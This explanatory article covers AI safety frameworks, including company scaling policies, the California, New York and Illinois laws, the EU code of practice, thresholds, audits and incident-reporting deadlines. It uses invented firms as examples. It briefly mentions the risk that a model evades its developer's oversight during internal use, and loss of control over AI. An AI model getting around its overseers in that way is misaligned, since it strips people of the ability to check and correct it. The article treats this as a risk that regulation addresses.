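# AI safety frameworks: how they join law, testing and company practice

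## What an AI safety framework is

An AI safety framework is a written set of rules for how an organisation identifies the dangers of its AI systems, tests for them, limits them and reports what it finds. The best-known examples come from the companies that build the most capable general models. OpenAI has a Preparedness Framework, Anthropic a Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve company frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require large developers to publish a framework.

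Most of these company documents are based on conditional promises. A developer names a dangerous ability that a future model might have and commits in advance to what it will do if tests find it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these if-then commitments. In the report's example, if a developer finds that a model can meaningfully help novices make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it has to add stronger security, release controls and real-time monitoring.

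Aviation, nuclear power and finance have long had formal ways of managing risk. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) proposed something similar for frontier AI, a week after Anthropic published the first policy of this type. The older industries learned much of what they know from accidents. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues argue that AI developers may not be able to do the same, because some harms could be irreversible and abilities can improve quickly and without warning.

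### Three documents with one name

People use the word "framework" for documents with quite different authors and force.

Some AI safety frameworks are voluntary risk-management standards. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes an AI Risk Management Framework, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001. Both suit any organisation that builds or uses AI, such as a hospital, a bank or an AI laboratory. They describe a process for managing risk and leave each organisation to decide which risks matter to it.

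The company policies are narrower. A frontier developer writes its own policy, applies it to its own models and can rewrite it. Most focus on a few severe dangers, mainly weapons of mass harm, cyberattacks and AI that automates AI research.

A statute can also require a framework. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) calls the document a "frontier AI framework" and defines it as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks"; the full text is in AGORA (2025), an online archive of AI laws. A large developer must write, publish, carry out and comply with its framework. The statute lists ten subjects the framework must address, but the developer decides what to promise under each. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, describes this as a deliberate bargain in which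 California trusts the companies to design their own practices, since they hold much of the expertise, and government bodies get the power to check what the companies claim.

Voluntary frameworks and binding law overlap. One of the ten subjects in SB 53 is how the developer has incorporated national and international standards, so a voluntary standard can enter a legal document. OpenAI's 2026 Frontier Governance Framework is voluntary in form, but the company designed it to match the three state laws, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026). Companies don't have to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, but signing is a way to show compliance with the binding EU AI Act.

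A statement of principles, such as "we develop AI responsibly", is not a safety framework, because it contains no commitment that an outsider could show the company had broken. METR's proposal was largely an attempt to get developers to go beyond such statements. Its index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, keeps to this distinction. For example, METR does not count IBM's summary of its governance practices as a safety framework.

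A model card, or system card, describes how the developer trained a single model, how it scored on tests and where it fails. A framework covers every model the company builds under it, including future ones. Readers usually go to the model card to find out what happened when the company applied its framework to a particular release.

A technical standard specifies a method, such as how to encrypt a file, so that different organisations do it the same way. An AI safety framework may draw on many technical standards, but it must also set out what a particular company will do when a test result is bad, which the standards leave open.

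### The working vocabulary

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models of its day. That definition is too vague for a statute, so lawmakers use training computation, the number of arithmetic operations used to produce the model. California's threshold is 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. The EU's threshold is 10^25, which covers more models. Training computation is a rough proxy for danger, but a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test what the model will be able to do.

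Training produces a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, where the developer can't monitor or stop them. Protecting the weights from theft is therefore a separate job from making the model's answers safe.

A threshold is a stated level of capability or risk that obliges the company to respond once a model reaches it. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well a protection works. These protections, called safeguards, include training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, restricting access, and guarding the weights. No safeguard is perfect, and the risk that remains once they are all in place is called residual risk.

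Residual risk is acceptable if it falls within the company's risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to take. Stelling and colleagues want companies to state this tolerance as a probability and a severity. For example, a company might set a limit of "no more than one chance in 10,000 each year of an incident that kills more than 50 people". They argue that a company that states no figure still has a tolerance, but it is only implied by the company's choice of safeguards, which makes it hard for outsiders to dispute.

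A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a company uses to convince other people that a system's risk is acceptable in a given use. Stelling and colleagues note that for frontier models, the argument usually rests on one of three claims: that the model lacks the dangerous ability, that the safeguards would prevent harm even if it had the ability, or that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

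An audit is an independent check against stated criteria that ends in a finding. Some people use the word loosely for any outside review. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a stricter definition, in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information assess a developer against relevant standards and verify its safety claims. Assurance is the broadest of these terms. It covers all the evidence and checking, including safety cases and audits, that give others grounds to believe a safety claim.

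An evaluator examines a model or a safeguard, while the auditor of a framework mostly examines the company. A developer can run excellent evaluations and still fail an audit if nobody acted on the results.

### What a company framework contains

Stelling and colleagues sort a framework's contents under four headings taken from older risk management. Bengio and colleagues find much the same four headings in the leading standards, under varying names. Each heading corresponds to a question.

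- Risk identification: what could go wrong? The developer lists known dangers, looks for unknown ones, and works out the steps by which a model's ability could turn into actual harm.
- Risk analysis and evaluation: how large is the risk, and how much is too much? This is where the tolerance and the thresholds belong. Stelling and colleagues want the thresholds in pairs, so that a given level of danger calls for a given strength of safeguard.
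- Risk treatment: what will the company do about it? The answers include security for the weights, limits on what users can get from the model, and a commitment to pause if the safeguards cannot be made good enough in time.
- Risk governance: who decides, and who checks them? A framework should name the people with the authority to release a model, the people who can challenge them, and what the public gets to see.

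These headings describe what a framework should contain, but not every published framework covers them all. In METR's comparison of twelve frameworks, all include safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a procedure for updates. Eleven cover the security of model weights, nine set capability thresholds, and eight state conditions under which the company would halt development. The frameworks from Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA have no capability thresholds, but each grades risk in some other way. NVIDIA, for example, scores its models from 1 to 5 and requires more senior approval at the top of the scale.

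A company that commits to a safeguard without setting a threshold for it is promising to be careful, but nobody outside the company can tell which test result would call for more care.

### One commitment, from statute to audit

Lawyers, testers and managers all work on a safety framework. An invented company, Harbeck AI, illustrates where their work meets. It earned more than $500 million last year and is training a model using more than 10^26 operations, which makes it a "large frontier developer" under California law.

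Harbeck's lawyers start from SB 53, which requires the company to publish how it defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. The law defines the catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through one of a few routes, including expert-level help with a biological weapon. It gives no figure for how much help is too much, so Harbeck has to choose one.

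The company's biologists and risk staff decide to worry about novices. They write that Harbeck will compare two groups of people with basic science degrees on a set of laboratory-planning tasks, one group with the model and the other with only the internet. If the model at least doubles the share of steps that people get right, Harbeck will not release it until a filter blocks 99% of expert attempts to extract weapons advice and the weights are secure against theft by criminal groups. Because tests can miss things, they add an alert line at 1.5 times, and any score above that line counts as if the model had reached the threshold. (Few real frameworks are this numerical. Most companies describe their thresholds in words.)

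The testers then find that the internet-only group gets 20% of the steps right and the group with the model gets 36%. That is 1.8 times as many, which is below the threshold but above the alert line, so the commitment applies.

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each put stronger safeguards on new models because their tests could no longer rule out that the models might help someone create biological weapons, according to an update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al., 2025). None of the three companies had shown that its model was dangerous.

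Harbeck's engineers build the filter, and outside experts make 2,000 attempts to get past it. Eighty succeed, so the filter blocks only 96% and the release has to wait. After more work, only 14 succeed, and the 99.3% block rate meets the company's commitment. The residual risk comes from attacks like those 14, methods the experts did not think of, and possible theft of the model's weights. A release committee compares this risk with the company's risk tolerance and approves the release.

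Harbeck must publish a transparency report by the day of release, and SB 53 allows it to include the report in the model card. The report has to summarise the risk assessment and its results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else the company did to follow its framework. Harbeck can redact the test questions to protect public safety if it explains the redaction and keeps the full text for five years. It may not mislead readers about whether it followed its framework. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation, but add that it is legally unclear what would count as one.

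The last step is the audit. California requires Harbeck to describe how it uses third parties to assess risk, but lets the company decide how much to use them. Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). The auditor must have expertise in frontier-model safety and no financial conflict of interest. Harbeck's auditor goes through the records to check that the study finished before the release, that somebody acted on the 1.8 result, and that the filter now running is the one that scored 99.3%. If an engineer swapped in a cheaper filter three weeks after launch, the auditor has a fair chance of finding out. A summary and a redacted report then go to the state and the public within 30 days.

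The auditor has less influence over Harbeck's decision to set the threshold at a doubling. The Illinois audit covers substantial compliance with the act and the company's internal controls, but Harbeck chose the number itself. If it had chosen a tenfold improvement, with an alert line at five, a score of 1.8 would have triggered nothing. Harbeck could then have released the model without the filter, published an accurate report and quite possibly passed the audit.

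## How frameworks moved from company pledges into law

In 2023 no US law required an AI developer to publish a safety framework. By July 2026 three states had passed such laws, and the documents these laws require are much like the ones companies were already writing for themselves.

### Pledges in 2023 and 2024

NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy later that year. Anthropic's policy was not an obvious model for legislation at the time. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that OpenAI was openly arguing that governments should license powerful models, while the European Union was hurrying to fit generative AI into its AI Act. President Biden's 2023 Executive Order 14110 set obligations for models trained with more than 10^26 operations.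 President Trump later rescinded the order, but all three state laws still use that threshold.

The Seoul commitments turned a few companies' practice into a shared promise. At a summit in South Korea on 21 May 2024, 16 AI developers pledged to publish a safety framework for their most capable models, manage risk throughout development and deployment, and withhold any model whose risks they judged unacceptable. By CSIS's count, the number of signatories has since grown to 20. CSIS thinks the light text probably resulted from weeks of negotiation with the companies before the summit. Signatories face no penalty beyond embarrassment if they break the commitments.

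### A European code and three state laws

The number of companies with a framework more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve, according to Bengio and colleagues. The EU published its code of practice for general-purpose AI the same year. The AI Act gives developers of the riskiest general-purpose models four broadly worded duties. Legislators left the details of how to carry them out to the code because the technology was so new.

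California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047, would have put duties on developers, operators of computing clusters and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 after the industry fought it. That month he asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, to help the state find a better approach. Their working group published its report in June 2025. That September Newsom signed SB 53, a much lighter bill from the same senator, Scott Wiener.

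New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December. Earlier versions required outside evaluation, protected whistleblowers and barred developers from deploying high-risk models, but the signed law left out these provisions. In California, legislators added a requirement for an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote.

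Illinois kept the requirement for a yearly independent audit in its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The bill passed the House unanimously and the Senate with five votes against, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, according to WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework on the day the House voted, as Mondaq points out. The state laws that influenced this framework were themselves shaped by earlier company documents.

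The Illinois law takes effect in stages. From January 2027 a company may not make material misstatements about whether it follows its framework, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The duty to have a framework starts a year later.

### The pledges of late 2026

While states passed laws, the federal government returned to pledges. On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and NVIDIA and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight for their frontier models. Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord leaves open the possibility of making these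 measures law.

The accord appoints no government auditor and sets no common testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes, but it has since gained deadlines. After a meeting on 3 December, the White House announced that the companies would form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Outsiders can check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, whereas most of the Seoul signatories' commitments were harder to check.

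The next day King Charles III launched the Dumfries House Principles at Buckingham Palace. He had brought AI leaders together in September at Dumfries House in Scotland. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy discussions, then ran confidential talks on the text. People from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon took part.

Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026) lists all ten principles. Examples are that prudence at the frontier is common sense, that AI should be safe, honest and transparent by design, and that people should share its benefits and burdens fairly. Another passage leaves absolute limits on biological weapons, self-replicating AI and attacks on critical systems to a future international agreement.

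The Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) calls the principles "a framework", but they aren't a safety framework as SB 53 and METR use the term, because they name no tests, thresholds or responsible officers. Ditchley says it aimed to state values for judging later choices, not to prescribe a regulatory system. Sir John Lazar, president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, welcomed the principles and said it was up to engineers to put them into practice.

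They may still have political uses. The British government wants to use its G20 presidency to build a coalition of countries willing to regulate AI, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). Stuart Russell, who leads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, praised the text but told the BBC that companies can't go on deciding alone.

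### How central have frameworks become?

US states and the EU now regulate catastrophic risk from the largest models mainly through frameworks. Frameworks are a small part of AI policy as a whole, and they are still voluntary under US federal policy.

Twelve companies had frameworks by the end of 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42. They include nearly all the leading Western developers. All twelve had signed the Seoul commitments, so on these figures about three in five signatories had produced the document they promised, and as many as eight had not. More than two dozen companies had signed the EU code by December 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Many of the others were small firms that build nothing near the frontier. Meta had not signed.

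These counts cover only what companies have promised to do. Bengio and colleagues call the company frameworks the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in use in AI. They add that outsiders rarely check whether companies comply, partly because most of the frameworks are so new.

Statutes are better evidence because a legislature has to vote for them. CSIS examined six state bills on frontier AI, and all of them required a framework. Three became law, Newsom vetoed one, and the bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were still under discussion in mid-2026. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a bipartisan draft of a federal law with the same core requirement.

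Six bills is a very small number compared with the hundreds of AI bills that legislators in a large majority of states introduced in 2024 alone. Most of those had nothing to do with frontier models. Colorado's AI Act, for instance, covers automated decisions about jobs, housing and credit.

Counting ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, or laws that cite NIST or ISO, would show how widely the general standards have spread, but not what frontier developers have promised.

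Word counts in policy documents can mislead. CSIS counted 55 uses of "security" in America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's 2025 strategy. The plan calls for better testing of frontier models, but it also treats much state regulation as an obstacle. "Safety" has been disappearing from official names during the same period in which states passed their framework laws. The AI Safety Summit of 2023 became the AI Action Summit in 2025 and the AI Impact Summit in 2026, and the British and American AI safety institutes both dropped the word from their titles.

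### Nine regimes with four things in common

CSIS found evidence of a consensus by comparing nine texts: the six state bills, the safety and security chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency framework that Anthropic had proposed to legislators. Under all nine, developers are expected to keep a safety framework, publish at least part of it, and assess and reduce the risks of their models. Nearly all also require security measures, such as protection for model weights.

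The texts differ in which models and dangers they cover. The EU's lower computing threshold covers more models, and its AI Office can also designate a model below that threshold as a systemic risk. The American bills focus on mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control and, in most cases, loss of control over AI. The EU adds harms to society, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. Frameworks written for different regimes can therefore differ greatly.

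The nine groups of lawmakers did not reach the same four duties independently, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the duties are sensible than it would otherwise be. According to CSIS, the same companies, academics and campaign groups worked on one text after another.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, supported SB 1047 and then led a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was a vice-chair for the code and a lead writer of California's report. Cuéllar, who co-led that report, also worked on the Carnegie study, *Trust but Verify*. By September 2026 he was Anthropic's head of global affairs and represented the company at Dumfries House.

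The bills also became more alike by dropping requirements. None of the newer ones includes SB 1047's shutdown requirement. CSIS thinks that once California had SB 53, a version that industry could accept, the other bills quickly moved towards it. It considers the shared measures a lowest common denominator. Some of the convergence therefore shows only what companies would accept.

### Frameworks outside the United States and the EU

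Asian governments also use the word "framework", mostly for documents that governments write. China published version 2.0 of its national AI Safety Governance Framework in 2025. This non-binding guidance sorts risks into categories and suggests countermeasures for each stage of development and use. None of the twelve company frameworks came from a Chinese developer. The nearest equivalent is a set of safety pledges by 17 Chinese companies, which China's AI Industry Alliance coordinated and published in December 2024 and updated in 2025.

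South Korea's framework act on AI sets requirements for "high-impact" systems in critical sectors, so it applies mainly according to how a system is used, while the American laws apply according to how much computation went into the model. The Korean company Naver also publishes an American-style framework. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) has issued a voluntary guide to governing generative AI.

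The G7's Hiroshima AI Process is an international reporting scheme. Developers answer a common set of questions about how they identify risks, test models and secure data, and at least 20 have published their answers. An analysis by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, found that few of the 20 organisations it studied disclosed their full methods. According to Bengio and colleagues, few systematically checked whether the controls they described made any difference in practice.

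Transparency about risk management has therefore spread well beyond the US and EU, but the stricter idea that companies should publish their own thresholds with commitments attached has spread much less. CSIS also notes that voices from the Global South are missing from the process that produced this stricter idea.

### What frameworks leave out

The framework laws cover very few companies. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI listed only three models above 10^26 operations, according to CSIS: Grok 3 and Grok 4 from xAI, and GPT-4.5 from OpenAI. That count is probably low, because Epoch has to estimate how much computation each model used. Mondaq reports projections of about 30 such models by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A few companies already account for a large share of what people use, and the state laws apply to any developer whose models are available to residents. Lawmakers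 estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the US AI market, according to WTOP News.

No federal law requires a framework. The administration has set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year ban on such laws but dropped it. The draft federal bill would set its own framework rules and block state laws about AI development for three years.

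The voluntary system faced a test in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. Anthropic gave it only to a limited group of vetted organisations. CSIS judges that decision consistent with the Seoul commitments but points out that no authority could have forced the company to make it; another developer might have released the model.

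The White House briefly considered government review of models before release, but in June it settled on a voluntary scheme in which companies give the government early access. On 12 June, however, the government used trade law to bind a frontier developer, issuing an export-control directive that blocked non-US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models.

Licensing and liability also lie outside frameworks. Licensing would require a company to get permission before it builds or releases a model, while a framework law lets the company decide for itself and explain its decision. Liability determines who pays after someone gets hurt. The Dumfries principles briefly state that developers and deployers should share responsibility for foreseeable harms, but even if a company follows its framework fully, it can remain unclear who would pay if the safeguards failed.

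### Why lawmakers took up the companies' own documents

Most bills that required something new failed, and the ones that passed stayed close to what the industry already did. Lobbying partly explains this, but company frameworks also had advantages for people drafting laws.

By the time Newsom signed SB 53, the biggest developers had already published frameworks, so legislators did not have to invent the document and companies could hardly argue that writing one was impossible. The frameworks were flexible, because a company can rewrite a test when the technology changes, which a legislature usually can't do in time. They were also public, so officials could compare companies' promises and hold each company to what it had written.

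*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), written by the working group that Newsom appointed, sets out the reasoning behind SB 53, though it endorses no particular bill. It argues that the AI industry has no settled norms for transparency and that outsiders know little about how companies get their data, test their models or protect them. It therefore recommends a "trust but verify" approach, in which developers first publish what they do and independent people then check it.

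The group drew on older industries for support. Its case studies of consumer products and energy favour building on an industry's knowledge while independently verifying its safety claims. The report uses the early internet to show that initial design choices can be very hard to undo, and so argues against waiting for serious harm before acting. It counts simulations, adversarial tests and the history of other technologies as evidence, along with observed harms.

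A law that requires companies to publish their frameworks also gives the state evidence that can guide later laws. *Trust but Verify* describes gathering this evidence as a main purpose of SB 53. The state collects it because acting too early may entrench the wrong rules, while waiting may leave people exposed.

SB 53 followed the report more closely on transparency than on verification. It includes publication duties, whistleblower protections and incident reporting, all of which the report favours. It left third-party evaluation optional, although the report also treats that as a key instrument. The Carnegie study argues that, a year after the law passed, California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

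SB 53 did not answer the objection Newsom gave when he vetoed SB 1047. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. The working group accepted that thresholds are imperfect and advised the state to be ready to change them, including what they measure. SB 53 still bases its thresholds on computation and revenue, so it would not require a framework from a small company with a dangerous specialised model. Legislators also dropped a clause that would have required the attorney general to report to them if smaller developers came to pose a catastrophic risk.

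## Working out which laws apply and meeting them with one document

At the end of 2026, a company has four laws to check before it writes a framework to satisfy the law: SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in Illinois, and the EU AI Act with its code of practice. The company can usually tell which ones cover it from how much computation went into the model, how much the company earned last year, where people use the model, and what the company's own staff do with the model.

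### Computation, revenue, place and internal use

All three state laws apply only above 10^26 operations of training computation. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it begins a training run that it intends to take past that threshold, so its duties can start months before it has anything to sell. Only the company's own computation counts, because SB 53, in AGORA's copy, defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. On a plain reading, the law doesn't cover a start-up that lightly adapts another firm's very large model.

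The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations of training compute, and a developer must notify the European Commission once it knows it is building a model that meets it. This threshold is less rigid than the American one because the Commission's AI Office can exempt a model above it, as METR notes in a comparison of the four regimes. The duties began on 2 August 2025. Hill (2025), in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, reported that the AI Office would be able to enforce them one year later for new models and two years later for existing ones.

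Revenue matters only under the American laws. A frontier developer is "large", and must meet the full set of duties, if it and its affiliates had combined gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies under common control, so a laboratory with no sales of its own is large if its group's revenue is above that threshold.

An American developer will rarely be exempt from these laws because of geography. California's SB 53 has no clause about territory. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York State". One New York customer would be enough, and arguably so would one New York research team. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has similar wording in its filing rule. The EU's test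 is whether the company puts the model on the EU market. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers will operate their models both in those states and nationwide.

Internal use is easy to overlook. The state laws define deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a company that keeps a model for its own engineers doesn't have to publish a transparency report on it. The company is still a frontier developer, because training the model is enough to make it one. If it is also large, its framework must cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The framework must also describe how the company reviews risks before it uses a model "extensively internally", a phrase that none of the laws defines. The company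 must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, which the state has to agree to in New York and Illinois.

EU law is less useful here because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

### Three invented companies

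Harbeck AI, the invented developer that had to fix its biology filter before release, used 3×10^26 operations, earned $2 billion last year and sells worldwide. California already requires it to publish a framework, issue a transparency report with each release, submit the quarterly summaries, report incidents, and give its risk staff an anonymous channel for raising concerns. Its compute is also thirty times the EU threshold.

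From 1 January 2027, Harbeck must also comply with laws in New York and Illinois. It may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in either state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the cost of administering the law. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, contact people and, if the company is private, anyone who owns 5% or more. This is the closest the American laws come to requiring a licence, but it is only a registration. A company that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

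Marlow Labs used 2×10^26 operations and earned $200 million. It is a frontier developer but not a large one, so no state requires it to write a framework. It still has to publish a short transparency report with details such as the release date, intended uses and restrictions. It also has to report critical safety incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and not retaliate against whistleblowers. The penalty clauses in all three laws apply only to large frontier developers, so Marlow cannot be fined under these laws for breaching those duties. A Californian employee who suffered retaliation could still sue, and the court could make Marlow pay the employee's legal fees.

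If Marlow sold in the EU, it would owe the same kind of risk assessment as Harbeck, because the EU has no revenue test. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Three per cent of Marlow's revenue is $6 million, so its maximum would be €15 million. If Marlow earned $600 million in 2027, it would become a large developer under SB 53 on 1 January 2028, with no grace period for writing the framework.

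Oster AI used 3×10^25 operations to train its model and sells only in the EU. No US state law covers the company, whatever its revenue, because the model is below the 10^26 threshold. The EU threshold is 10^25, so Oster AI has to assess and reduce the model's systemic risks and report serious incidents.

Oster can sign the code of practice or show that it complies in some other adequate way. The Commission expects companies that don't sign to explain their measures, for instance by comparing them with the code's, and warns that they may get more requests for information and for access to their models (guidelines quoted in Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*). For a small firm, signing is probably cheaper. Oster also has to keep a running total of the computation used to train its model, since another 7×10^25 operations of fine-tuning would bring the same model to the American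 threshold.

Marlow's model took almost seven times as much computation as Oster's. But Marlow never has to write a framework if it stays out of Europe, while Oster has to write one if it signs the code. This is because the state laws exempt companies with little money, whereas the EU exempts models that took little computation.

### What a framework must contain

Three of the four regimes require almost the same document.

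| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (AI Safety Measures Act) | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who needs a framework | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Same, for models with a link to New York | Same as California | Signatories with a model above 10^25 operations, or one that the AI Office designates |
| Required contents | Ten subjects: use of outside standards; thresholds; safeguards; review before release or extensive internal use; third-party assessment; updates; security of unreleased weights; incidents; internal governance; risks of internal use | The same ten, "in detail" | The same ten | How the company assesses and reduces systemic risks, how it decides whether they are acceptable, who is responsible for them, and more |
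| Who sees it | The public | The public | The public | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where that helps to assess or reduce risk |
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for incident reports and filing; 1 January 2028 for the framework and yearly audit | 2 August 2025; enforcement of the AI Act's duties from 2 August 2026 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

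The state columns match because New York rewrote its law. Governor Hochul signed an amendment to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, three months after signing the act itself, according to Pozza, Scott and White (2026). The amendment repealed the original article before it took effect and replaced it with one that follows California's law, often word for word.

One of the few changes matters for anyone drafting a framework. California requires a developer to describe how it "approaches" each of the ten subjects, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. A paragraph of good intentions could meet California's wording but would be harder to defend under New York's, though the New York act doesn't define "detail" and it may take a court case to settle what the word requires. New York has also put the law under an office in its Department of Financial Services, which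 can write further rules, including one that requires developers to submit their frameworks.

The one technical duty the Illinois text adds is to put the summaries in a transparency report in a machine-readable format, so that others can check claims about models more easily. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) advises developers to start from the framework and reports they have already prepared for California or New York. This is sound advice because the ten subjects are the same.

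The fines are small compared with these companies' revenues. A $1 million fine is 0.05% of Harbeck's annual revenue, although an attorney general might find several violations in one episode. The European maximum for Harbeck would be $60 million.

### What the EU AI Office can enforce

In the first year of the EU duties, the AI Office received information from developers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues, but it had no power to punish anyone. The dialogues continue, and the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes them as the first tool of choice.

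Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to use formal powers when dialogue with a developer isn't enough. It can require the developer to hand over information, ask for access to a model to run its own evaluations, order the developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines. It can also ask the developer to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The state laws provide for money penalties but nothing like a recall. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026) reports that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests within a month of gaining these powers.

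The code is voluntary, so the AI Office enforces the AI Act and not the code. In California, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework, even if the promise it broke went well beyond what the state required. This difference affects how a careful lawyer will write the document.

### One incident, seven deadlines

The regimes also set different deadlines for reporting incidents. Suppose it is March 2027, when incident reporting rules are in force in all four.

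At nine o'clock on Monday 1 March, Harbeck's security team confirms that someone has copied the weights of its newest model. Nobody has been hurt. Under the EU code, this is a serious cybersecurity breach, and Harbeck has five days to report it. No state deadline has started, because under the state laws stealing weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury.

At nine on Thursday 4 March, police tell Harbeck that a gang has used the stolen copy to cut off electricity in parts of Belgium and New York State. A man in Belgium has died because his home ventilator stopped. Several people in New York are seriously injured. The gang still controls equipment that supplies two hospitals.

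| Deadline (calendar days) | What Harbeck must do | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 5 March, 9:00 | Warn the police or another suitable authority about the danger to life | 24 hours, all three states |
| Saturday 6 March | Report the disruption of critical infrastructure to the AI Office | EU, 2 days |
| Saturday 6 March | Report the theft of the weights to the AI Office | EU, 5 days from 1 March |
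| Sunday 7 March, 9:00 | Report to New York's Department of Financial Services, and to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general | 72 hours, New York and Illinois |
| Sunday 14 March | Report the death to the AI Office | EU, 10 days |
| Friday 19 March | Report to California's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, California |
| Friday 19 March | Report the other serious harm to people and property to the AI Office | EU, 15 days |

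After that, Harbeck must send the EU's AI Office a further report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports have to explain the root cause, the chain of events and what the company has done in response.

California passed its law first and has the latest deadline, twelve days after those of New York and Illinois. Harbeck would probably write one short report over the weekend and send it to all three states. The states ask for nearly the same information: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain statement of what happened and, on their reporting forms, whether the incident involved internal use. All three let a company amend the report later.

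Harbeck can't safely wait until it is certain before reporting an incident. In New York and Illinois, the 72-hour reporting period starts when a company knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) points out that the EU's two-day rule applies even when the company only reasonably suspects that its model caused the disruption. California's SB 53 gives companies 15 days from "discovering" the incident but doesn't define "discovering".

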